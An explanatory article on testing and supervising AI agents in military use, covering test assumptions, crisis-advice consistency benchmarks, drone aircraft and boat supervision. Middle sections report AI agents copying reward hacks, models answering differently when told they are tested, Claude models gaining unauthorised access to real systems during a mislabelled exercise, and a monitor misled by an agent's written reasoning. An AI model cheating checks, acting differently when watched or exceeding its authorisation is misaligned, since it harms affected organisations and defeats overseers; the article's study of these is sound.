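Testers examine one version of a system under chosen conditions, and someone then infers how it will behave in the field. Richard and colleagues divide this reasoning into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that the colonel's planning software will not leave an attack without its screening platoon. The evidence might be 500 simulated attacks in which it never did. The argument gives reasons to believe that the simulated attacks are enough like the real one for the evidence to support the claim. Richard and colleagues think that agents mainly weaken the argument. The 500 results are still true, and the army may have followed every testing rule, but the results are a less reliable guide to the next attack.

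To find out what such arguments depend on, they collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then asked what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and concluded that the properties of agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption about the thing tested | What an agent does that weakens it |
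|---|---|
| Testers can describe and group its possible behaviour | Builds new actions out of the tools it has |
| Testers can specify its inputs | Chooses which sources to query |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | Gains tools, databases and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Feeds each step into the next, and may carry memory from one trial to another |
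| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Changes as its memory grows, with no new version number |
| Its goal stays the same | Adjusts its priorities as circumstances change |
| Its parts behave together as they did separately | Passes work to other agents in free text that no tester has seen |
| A person can supervise it | Acts, changes and delegates in ways that are hard to follow |

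Nobody can test every case, so testers group similar cases and try a few from each group. This is reasonable for a radio, where testers can try a few frequencies from each band because neighbouring frequencies behave much alike. With an agent that reassigns units, testers can miss the danger of moving the screening platoon if they have grouped that move with harmless transfers.

Richard and colleagues illustrate the assumption about repeated trials with two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system. Small variations add up over the long planning cycle, so the staffs receive different options even though neither has made a mistake. Both plans may be good, but if the staffs belong to neighbouring battalions, one plan may have its battalion cross the river at dawn while the other relies on that battalion to hold the near bank. The systems may also finish at different times.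 Reviewing either plan alone cannot reveal these differences, so an army has to run the same problem many times and record how much the plans and completion times vary.

In another scenario, a system maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. When the watch changes, the relieving officer inherits the system's observations and inferences with nothing to distinguish them. Suppose radar loses a ship at two in the morning and the system infers that it kept sailing east. The officer who arrives at four sees a ship on the screen and may plan around it, although nobody has detected it for two hours. Stored inferences that did not exist during the system's test now affect what it shows, but the software version has not changed, so no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would return the system to its tested state, but the navy bought it partly for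 that memory.

In one example of interaction, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same operation. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces. Testing each agent separately would miss the conflict because it exists only in the combined plan. Staff officers planning together might have noticed it in conversation.

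### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a claim as broad as "this planning system is reliable", but that narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature. The ten narrower claims they list cover whether testers can specify the system, whether it stays stable, and whether its agents work together as expected.

One way to make a narrow claim about an agent is to state the role and conditions it covers. Developers of automated cars already do this with road types, speeds and weather. An army can say that its software plans road resupply for one battalion while the radio link works. These limits will be less dependable than a car's, because an enemy who learns them will try to create conditions outside them.

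Testing can also show how much the software's behaviour varies. If it keeps the bridge guarded in 95 of 100 independent runs, the true rate for that task, version and starting memory is probably between 89% and 98%. Once the software is in service, the staff can keep a frozen copy of the approved version and give it some of the same inputs as the working copy. If the two copies' plans differ more than plans usually do between runs, the working copy's memory has probably changed its behaviour. Testers can then remove or alter individual memories to find the cause.

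A third covers rules that a separate program can enforce before an action takes effect. The program could block any transfer of a unit with a screening task unless the colonel has approved it. This is probably the strongest protection on the list, but it only works for rules that someone can state exactly, and nobody can write such a rule for "respect the commander's intent".

Testers need to examine an agent's steps to make claims about its methods. Language models can read thousands of runs to help with this, but they need testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judging model's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

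Testers have to examine a team as a whole, introduce deliberate faults to see how far they spread, and repeat the approval when agents join or leave. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time alone. They also cite a review in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported improvements smaller than the variation between runs. An army could easily buy such a design for a reported improvement that is only random variation.

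Some of this evidence becomes available only after the system enters service. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval as a decision that someone must renew each time it expires, with a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The study's main limitation is that Richard and colleagues ran no trials. They inferred the problems with testing from descriptions of agents and test methods, so they cannot show how much less confidence any particular test provides. They also relied on public documents, and classified programmes or informal practices may already fill some of the gaps. Many of the proposed remedies are recent and have not been tried in command and control. The Pentagon's promises about Agent Network depend on the last assumption, that a person can supervise the system, but Richard and colleagues largely left it for future research.

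The eight assumptions need not hold perfectly for past performance to be useful. A staff officer violates most of them, since he remembers, reinterprets orders and talks to colleagues in ordinary language, yet armies still rely on his record. But armies have learned over centuries roughly how officers vary, and an officer's mistakes stay mostly in his own battalion. Researchers are only beginning to measure how much violating these assumptions affects agents' behaviour, mostly in settings other than military headquarters.

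### Asking a model the same question again

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran the largest recent test of whether language models give consistent advice in a crisis. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. By varying the country and some of the wording, the researchers produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times. These are some of the results for escalation:

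| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

The 43% is not as bad as it sounds, because even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give five matching answers on only 44% of prompts. However, at least four of that model's five answers would match on about 84% of prompts, and in the experiment this happened on only 67%. The models must therefore have been consistent on some prompts and far less consistent on others. A headquarters can ask its own standard questions repeatedly to find out which ones get inconsistent answers.

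Consistency also depended on the subject. All five answers matched on 65% of arms-control prompts and on 99% of prompts about acquiring nuclear weapons, which the models nearly always advised against. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The test has no human comparison, so it can't show whether officers would be more consistent than the models. The models had to pick from a list, whereas a real adviser could ask for more information or attach conditions. The models also ran at a temperature of 1, which allows considerable randomness. In a non-military study, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), two models gave nearly identical answers to survey questions across ten runs at a temperature of 0.2, though a third was noticeably less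 stable. A headquarters can therefore reduce variation by lowering the temperature, but the software may then just repeat the same bad advice.

An earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), found that all five models it examined, now long out of date, gave free-form answers that were inconsistent in substance and not only in wording. Answers to questions about a specific incident varied less than answers to questions about the crisis as a whole. The researchers suspected that a specific incident leaves fewer sensible options, so staffs may get more consistent advice by asking narrower questions.

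Some patterns in models' behaviour are more stable than their individual answers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) analysed 320 games played by four models. The models differed greatly in how often they started a war, but changing the game's conditions shifted their behaviour in the same directions. Testing may therefore show that a model becomes more aggressive under certain conditions, even if it can't predict what the model will recommend in a particular case.

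### When agents copy one another's cheating

A team of agents can behave much worse than its members do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents.

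With one widely tested model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. When Vaid changed only the label, marking the cheat as rejected, fewer agents copied it, but most still did. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The rejected cheat still showed them a method that worked, while every honest solution had failed.

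Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread of cheating. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat; in one experiment, 82% of agents then cheated despite the warning.

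The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival OpenAI model.

Suppose the colonel's planning agents share a record, and one finds that the automatic checker approves plans with the fuel requirement left blank. If the others do the same, the headquarters will have approved plans that nobody can carry out. We can't estimate how likely this is from Vaid's results, because all the tasks were programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the results do show that testing each agent alone could miss the problem. An exercise for a team of agents should therefore include an impossible task and one planted bad example, and the staff should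 count how many agents follow the example.

The results also suggest that someone should remove a bad plan from the shared record, because marking it as rejected is not enough if other agents can still read it. Replacing the agents may help too. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

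### When a model takes the real world for a simulation

An exercise can mislead the people running it if a model behaves differently because it is in an exercise. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of winning had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models afterward.

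Few exercises would contain such a blunt hint, and the experiment doesn't show that models would notice a subtler one. But an army can easily test for this by running the same scenario with and without the word "exercise" in the orders. If the recommendations change, the exercise results are a poor guide to wartime behaviour.

Anthropic's Claude models made the opposite error in tests. The company told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulated cybersecurity exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic first reported in July 2026 that the models had treated these systems as part of the exercise.

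In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs of this. The model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which the model explained away inconvenient evidence, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

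Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as these four. It also found no sign that the models in these four pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but an army may give that instruction.

In an exercise, telling an agent "this is a simulation" does not protect anyone. Engineers have to separate the exercise network from real systems and check the separation themselves. The orders should also name the systems that the agent may touch, which none of the prompts in these incidents did. Making clear what is authorised can make a difference. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had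 authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated. Military testers could add such cases, in which the agent should stop and report that it cannot finish.

Whoever monitors the agent should judge its actions separately from its explanations. In the worst incident, one of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A watch officer who reads the agent's reasons first could easily make the same mistake.

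Newer models did better in a simulated replication, but the result is hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two later models in about 30%. The later models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated. To learn how they would act when they judge the consequences to be real, testers need an exercise realistic enough that the models mistake it for a real operation, but the same realism may keep staff from noticing that an agent has reached a real network.

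## Planning and supervising when a machine may surprise

Tests cannot reveal everything an agent might do, so the people supervising it need a plan for surprises. In autumn 2025 Major Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, stood by to take over from an agent flying a collaborative combat aircraft. These uncrewed jets will accompany crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that he went from being a pilot to "something like a dog handler" with a single keystroke.

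The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a marked area of the map, and work out which way to turn to stay there. An ordinary autopilot could have done this easily, but this was the first live flight of such an aircraft under the new autonomy software. When the aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, he sent it to a heading the team had chosen before the flight, to reduce the chance that it would turn unexpectedly again and hit another aircraft. The team also had an expert on call, which a pilot in combat will not have.

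Search argues that operators should not stop an agent every time it surprises them. The Air Force is paying for agents because they can find solutions nobody wrote down, so their behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". Pilots have learned to treat odd behaviour as a malfunction, which makes sense for software that should only follow its programmers' rules. If operators treat agents the same way and stop whatever they don't understand, Search argues, the service might as well buy remote-controlled drones.

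His only example from a real flight, however, is a surprise he judged to be wrong. The good surprise in his article, a wingman that saves a pilot by distracting an opponent, is hypothetical. Some evidence comes from simulators. In 2020 an agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly with head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because they risk a collision. The same move on a real training flight could kill someone, so whether a surprise is correct depends on the setting as well as on the agent's skill.

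### A manual for commanding agents

Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units, has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft. Search has reviewed them and says no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". He proposes a single manual for supervising agents, whatever aircraft they fly. The Air Force already has manuals of this kind for flight testing and for moving patients by air. The new aircraft also share core software, so a lesson from one type could help the crews of another.

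The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A pilot who has spent 20 years supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2 bomber's mission, but an agent that learned to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to bombing more easily than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. Search would therefore rate small tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release, and compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training.

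He also wants to replace intuition with measured probabilities. Simulators could produce a heatmap of how reliably the agent performs each task in each set of conditions. Operators would still have to ask whether the simulator's sensor data were as poor as those in combat, and whether the latest update had introduced a bug.

The operator's attention is the third input. A fighter pilot intercepting an enemy at top speed may be able to send the agent only one command every five minutes. Under Search's scheme, a task becomes harder when it needs commands more often than the operator can give them. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that the service could end up "drowning people in the data" from these aircraft.

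Search does not say how to combine the inputs, but one simple way is

chance of an uncorrected error = chance of an error × (1 − chance that the operator corrects it in time)

Suppose an agent starts to leave its area on 2% of laps. A pilot with little else to do corrects 90% of these errors, so the agent actually leaves its area on 0.2% of laps. During an intercept, he corrects only 20%, and the figure rises to 1.6%. The risk is eight times as high although the agent has not changed, so a manual that listed only the agent's reliability would mislead him about the risk.

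### Good surprises and bad ones

An operator may or may not expect what an agent does, and it may be right or wrong for the mission.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Let the agent continue | Use the response planned for this fault, and avoid the conditions that cause it |
| Unexpected | Let the agent continue, and record what it did | Step in, and find out why it happened |

Supervisors who rely on surprise alone to notice faults are likely to miss some, because people tend not to examine behaviour they expect. For example, an aircraft with a failed camera may still fly exactly the planned route.

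When something unexpected happens, the operator may not have time to find out whether it is right. He can still act sensibly if he knows what each mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the surprise is good, G the benefit he loses by stopping a good one, and H the harm from letting a bad one continue. He should let the agent continue only if

q > H / (G + H)

Suppose the agent made 40 unexpected turns in simulation and instructors judged 30 of them good, so q is 0.75.

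| Situation | G | H | q must exceed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone over empty country | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | Let it continue |
| A crewed tanker aircraft nearby | 1 | 50 | 0.98 | Stop it |
| The turn may draw a missile away from a crewed fighter | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | Let it continue |

The turn looks the same each time, and the pilot knows equally little about why it happens. Planners can work out most of G and H before take-off and give the pilot a default for each phase of the flight. Search's intervention fits this rule, since his team had little to gain from an odd turn and a collision could have killed people.

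Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. A jet can't halt in the air, so the operator needs a heading that he knows is clear, as Search had. A stopped boat may drift into another boat's path. Planners should choose a safe action for each phase too.

Stopping good surprises wastes some of what the agent can do. If pilots interrupt every unexpected turn, they also never see how the turns would have ended, so they cannot estimate q. A squadron could still find out by loading each interrupted situation into a simulator and letting the agent finish. An air force that finds its pilots have been too cautious can relax the rules later, but it cannot undo a collision. Pilots should therefore probably stop most doubtful surprises near other people until they have a better estimate of q, and allow more of them where only the machine is at risk.

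### A patrol that loses a corner

Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. Suppose an uncrewed jet films the ground while circling clockwise just inside the edge of a 40 km-wide square north of the colonel's battalion. A fighter pilot supervises it while flying his own mission. From 10:00 to 11:00, a crewed surveillance plane needs to fly at the same height in the north-east corner, a square 10 km wide.

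A human pilot would fly round the closed corner without much thought. The agent might turn south-east early and pass outside the corner, which shortens the lap while its cameras still cover the open ground. Or it might fly straight across it, because that route is 14 km instead of 20. In both cases, the supervising pilot may see only an unexpected turn to the south-east.

The planners' first tool is the operating envelope, the stated limits of place, time, task and conditions within which an agent may act. For this patrol, it might allow filming in clear weather over a rectangular area. With the corner removed, the area has six sides, so an agent tested only in rectangles is now outside its envelope, even though its mission is the same. The staff could assign it the western three quarters of the square, which is still a rectangle, but this would leave 300 square kilometres of open ground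 unwatched, a fifth of the available area.

If they keep the six-sided area, they need a boundary that a separate program enforces, with enough room for the jet to turn. For a jet flying straight at the boundary, the room it needs is about

v·t + v² / (g·tan φ)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it starts to turn, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle at which it banks. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the turn itself takes up about 4.1 km. A program that reacts in one second brings the total to 4.3 km, and a pilot who needs 20 seconds brings it to 8.1 km. In the five minutes that Search's busy pilot may need between commands, the jet flies 60 km, more than the width of the whole area. No amount of diligence would let him guard this boundary himself.

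The plan should also state when the boundary applies. The jet takes just over a minute to fly diagonally across the corner, so the corner should close to it several minutes before 10:00. The corner can close at a set time, but it should reopen only after a message confirms that the surveillance plane has left, because the plane may be late.

Permissions that expire protect against the pilot forgetting to withdraw them. The jet's permission to choose a route could lapse when the area changes, and the jet would then fly a fixed loop until the pilot renewed the permission. Otherwise, permission he gave at nine, when the sky was empty, would still apply at ten with a crewed plane nearby. An expired permission should never cancel a manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

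If the link fails, the jet should follow fixed instructions that everyone nearby knows, as conventional aircraft do. Freedom to improvise is least useful here, because other crews can't ask the agent what it plans. The staff must also update those instructions when the corner closes, since the jet's usual way home may cross it. If the link fails at 9:50, before the jet receives the new boundary, it will keep using the old one. So the surveillance plane should stay out of the corner, or fly at a different height, until the jet confirms that it has received the change.

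Reserves reduce what is lost by stopping a doubtful surprise. If a second aircraft or a ground radar can watch the same ground, the pilot loses little by sending the jet home, so G is small. The reserve should not depend on the same software. The Air Force had such a reserve in April 2026, when a General Atomics YFQ-42A, one of its two types of collaborative combat aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off. The company grounded the type for about six weeks, but airmen flew Anduril's rival YFQ-44A during that time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026).

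Before 10:00, the staff can also rehearse the change by running the six-sided area several hundred times in a simulator. If the agent enters the closed corner in 12 of 400 runs, they should use the rectangle instead. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises the key to operators' trust in these aircraft. But a simulator can contain the same errors as the aircraft's software. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the April crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A simulator with the same wrong figures could have shown a perfect take-off. A heatmap of the agent alone would not have shown the fault either, because it was in the software for basic flying, which is separate from the agent that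 carries out the pilot's directions.

The last tool is to give the agent more authority as it builds a track record. It might first fly a fixed loop, then choose its own route within a rectangle, then within areas of other shapes, and only then fly near crewed aircraft. Success in rectangular areas is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when a corner of the area is closed. After a software update, the agent should go back a stage until it has repeated its earlier results. Search expects agents eventually to control a whole flight, from engine start to return, except for choosing targets and using weapons.

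The Air Force is also expanding these aircraft's tasks in stages, though it ordered both types into production in June 2026, before some important tests. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), the YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July and the YFQ-42A did so in November. Both will take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. The missile shots show that the aircraft can release a weapon safely, but they are little evidence of how an agent behaves when its task changes. Emerald Flag might provide more, but the service plans to publish only limited details.

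### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a Californian harbour for a US Navy test when the uncrewed boat accelerated and capsized the support boat. The captain went into the water but was rescued without serious injury. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the uncrewed boat's engine, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

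Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from L3Harris. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on its autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from all other objects, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped away, slowed, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat overturned. The GARC then turned back towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his vessel between them, and a third towboat picked the man up. The incident took about three minutes.

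The operator's mistake started the accident, but the software and the procedure allowed it to do so much harm. The distance rule made sense at sea, but the boat couldn't obey it on a tow line. Anyone who knew about the rule and the tow could have predicted that the boat would pull away, so this was hardly a case of an agent finding a clever solution. But the rule doesn't explain why the boat turned back. Autonomy was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea, but a single message from the dock could override that procedure, and the captain nearest the danger had no way to take control.

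Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. These changes directly address this accident, but a towboat captain would still need a switch to cut the engine of a boat that has already started moving. L3Harris defended its software and said that the operator did not work for the company.

A few weeks later, during another Navy test off California, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's side, leapt over its deck and landed back in the water. According to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, Saronic built one boat and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat struck a wave just before it rode up.

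A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software. Public evidence on the July collision does not show who gave which commands, or why the moving boat failed to avoid the other. But the stalled boat was a visible hazard, and officials were already working on it. A rule requiring all nearby boats to slow down or stop clear of a stalled one might have prevented the collision even with the fault unrepaired. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris.

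The boats have since taken on more serious work. In 2026 a Saronic boat rescued a helicopter crew at sea, according to *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026). *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in July that year the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire exercise. These achievements don't show whether accidents have become rarer. To show that, the Navy would have to publish the number of accidents and near misses alongside the hours its boats have spent at sea.

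Civilian operators have had trouble with supervision too. In August 2024 a pleasure boat ran over an uncrewed boat collecting water samples on Lake Erie. The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted the watchkeeping for the uncrewed boat and issued six safety recommendations in October 2026, according to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026).

### Operators as dog handlers

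Search compares his job with a dog handler's only in passing, but Wood builds an approach on the comparison. Wood argues that people who work with opaque and partly unpredictable systems should see themselves as handlers rather than users. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but after long training together can often sense when the dog is about to misbehave. On this view, familiarity matters more than transparency. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why it behaves that way.

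The comparison is most useful for training. Wood wants future handlers to be present while developers are still training the system, so that they see its data and mistakes. They would also try to trick and break it, take part in repairs after a mission, and have some say in its retraining. A pilot who had spent a week trying to trick an agent into crossing a boundary would probably know which shapes of area it handles badly. The Air Force plans to buy far too many aircraft for every pilot to join the developers, but instructors could do so and then teach the other pilots to break the agent in a simulator.

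Wood also uses the comparison to assign responsibility. A handler who lets a dog off the leash answers for what it does, and the handler of a weapon would likewise have a clear duty to halt a strike that would endanger too many civilians. But a dog's handler usually holds the leash and has helped to train the dog. In the June accident, the operator on the dock could send commands, the captain at the other end of the tow line could not, and someone else had set the 80-metre rule. Naming one of them the handler would not have given that person control over what the others controlled. A force that names a handler must therefore give that person the means to stop the machine and report every change to its software to them.

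Wood acknowledges other differences between dogs and machines. A dog's mistake affects one dog, whereas networked machines can share a fault. Machines fail because of programming errors, jamming or poisoned data, so the warning signs differ from a dog's. A dog can also show sincere loyalty, but it is unclear whether a machine could.

People may also become too attached to a machine that the army bought to take risks for them. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. Among other remedies, Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that engineers can move to another vehicle, so that the handler keeps working with the same program if the vehicle is lost. That could make the loss of a robot easier to accept, but it might also deepen the handler's attachment to the program and make the handler slower to report its faults.

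Search and Wood disagree most about intuition. Search calls for measured probabilities, while Wood values a handler's trained "gut feelings" because they are fast. Klein, who had interviewed the fire lieutenant, examined expert intuition with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist more sceptical of it. They concluded in 2009 that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular and people get good feedback on their judgments. A dog handler's work often meets both conditions. The dog changes slowly and gives signals with its ears and posture, and the handler soon sees whether a hunch was right. An agent may give no such signals on a screen, and an update can change its behaviour overnight.

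Wood argues philosophically and reports no experiment with handlers, but an air force could run one. Half of a group of new operators, chosen at random, would take part in the agent's training, and the other half would spend the same number of hours with the finished agent. Before each simulated patrol, everyone would estimate the chance that the agent would leave its area. If the operators who took part in the training predicted better, the researchers could install an update and repeat the test. If the advantage disappeared, the air force would have to set aside time after every update for handlers to get to know the agent again.

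## How many machines a person can direct, and how the staff must change

Armies buy autonomous machines partly so that one person can direct many of them, whereas a dog handler usually works with one dog. The number of machines a person can direct depends on how often each one needs help and how long the help takes.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve. If NT (neglect time) is how long a robot can work alone and IT (interaction time) is how long a person then has to attend to it,

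fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose the colonel's uncrewed supply vehicles can each drive for five minutes before they need a new instruction. If an operator takes 30 seconds to give one, he can direct (5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 11 vehicles. If he takes two minutes, he can direct only (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5. To get back to 11 at that speed, the army would need vehicles that can drive alone for 20 minutes, so a screen that helps the operator give instructions faster may be cheaper than better vehicles.

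The measured number of machines one person can direct varies widely with the task, so a figure from one task is a poor guide to staffing another. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 for an ordinary robot and 2.30 for one that could plan, which means that an ordinary robot took up about 60% of a person's time and a planning robot about 43%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes simulated searches by Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots could supervise four aircraft even in complex situations.

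The formula also assumes that the operator can switch between vehicles instantly. In practice he first has to recall where the next one was going and find out what has happened since. *FleetScape* (2026) notes that many interfaces make this harder by spreading the information across separate camera feeds, data panels and maps. If regaining the picture takes time R,

fan-out = (NT + R + IT) / (R + IT)

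With R and IT both at 30 seconds, the operator can serve 6 vehicles instead of 11.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the vehicles take turns. Suppose the 11 vehicles in the earlier example need help at random moments, and switching takes no time. In a standard queueing model, the operator is then busy 84% of the time, and each vehicle waits a little over a minute on average for its 30 seconds of help.

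In war, a single cause often stops several machines at once, so they wait longer for the operator's help. If jamming stops six vehicles at once and each needs a minute of the operator's time, the last one waits five minutes. If a stationary vehicle is likely to draw fire after two minutes, one operator can safely look after only three vehicles.

In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to a model of one person supervising several drones. The number of drones the model predicted one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators took time to notice that a drone needed attention. It still fell by 36% for highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions. An army that staffs for average demand will therefore have too few operators during busy periods, unless it keeps a second operator on call or buys vehicles that can hide and wait.

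### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA tested much larger groups in a programme called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held six field exercises at mock towns where the Army practises urban fighting. At the last one, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a single commander supervised a swarm of about 100 ground robots and small drones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

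The robots were cheap commercial models that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, bombs, civilians and pieces of intelligence. A bomb tag could disable a robot by radio until a "medic" device revived it.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders mostly to groups of robots. To have a building watched, the commander selected it and chose a tactic, and a dispatcher program picked suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and replaced others whose batteries were low. Disabled drones flew home by themselves. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

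The team did much of the thinking before the mission, writing plans in phases and testing them in a simulator. During the mission, the commander started each phase and sent robots to follow up what others had found.

To measure workload, the researchers recorded each commander's heart-rate variability, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload, and a standard model of a similar job supplied the visual estimate. Every five seconds, the system combined the five estimates into one score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

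The score reached overload in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that the commanders crossed the threshold often, but "just for a few minutes at a time", and still completed their missions. A few minutes can be too long if that is when the robots most need help, so an army should consider how long each peak lasts and what is happening during it, as well as the total share of time spent in overload.

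The exercise is good evidence that one person can run such a mission, but weaker evidence that an ordinary sergeant could. It had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The neural networks were trained on data from people doing a different job, supervising a simulated aircraft. The visual score is also doubtful, since looking around inside a headset is probably much of the work.

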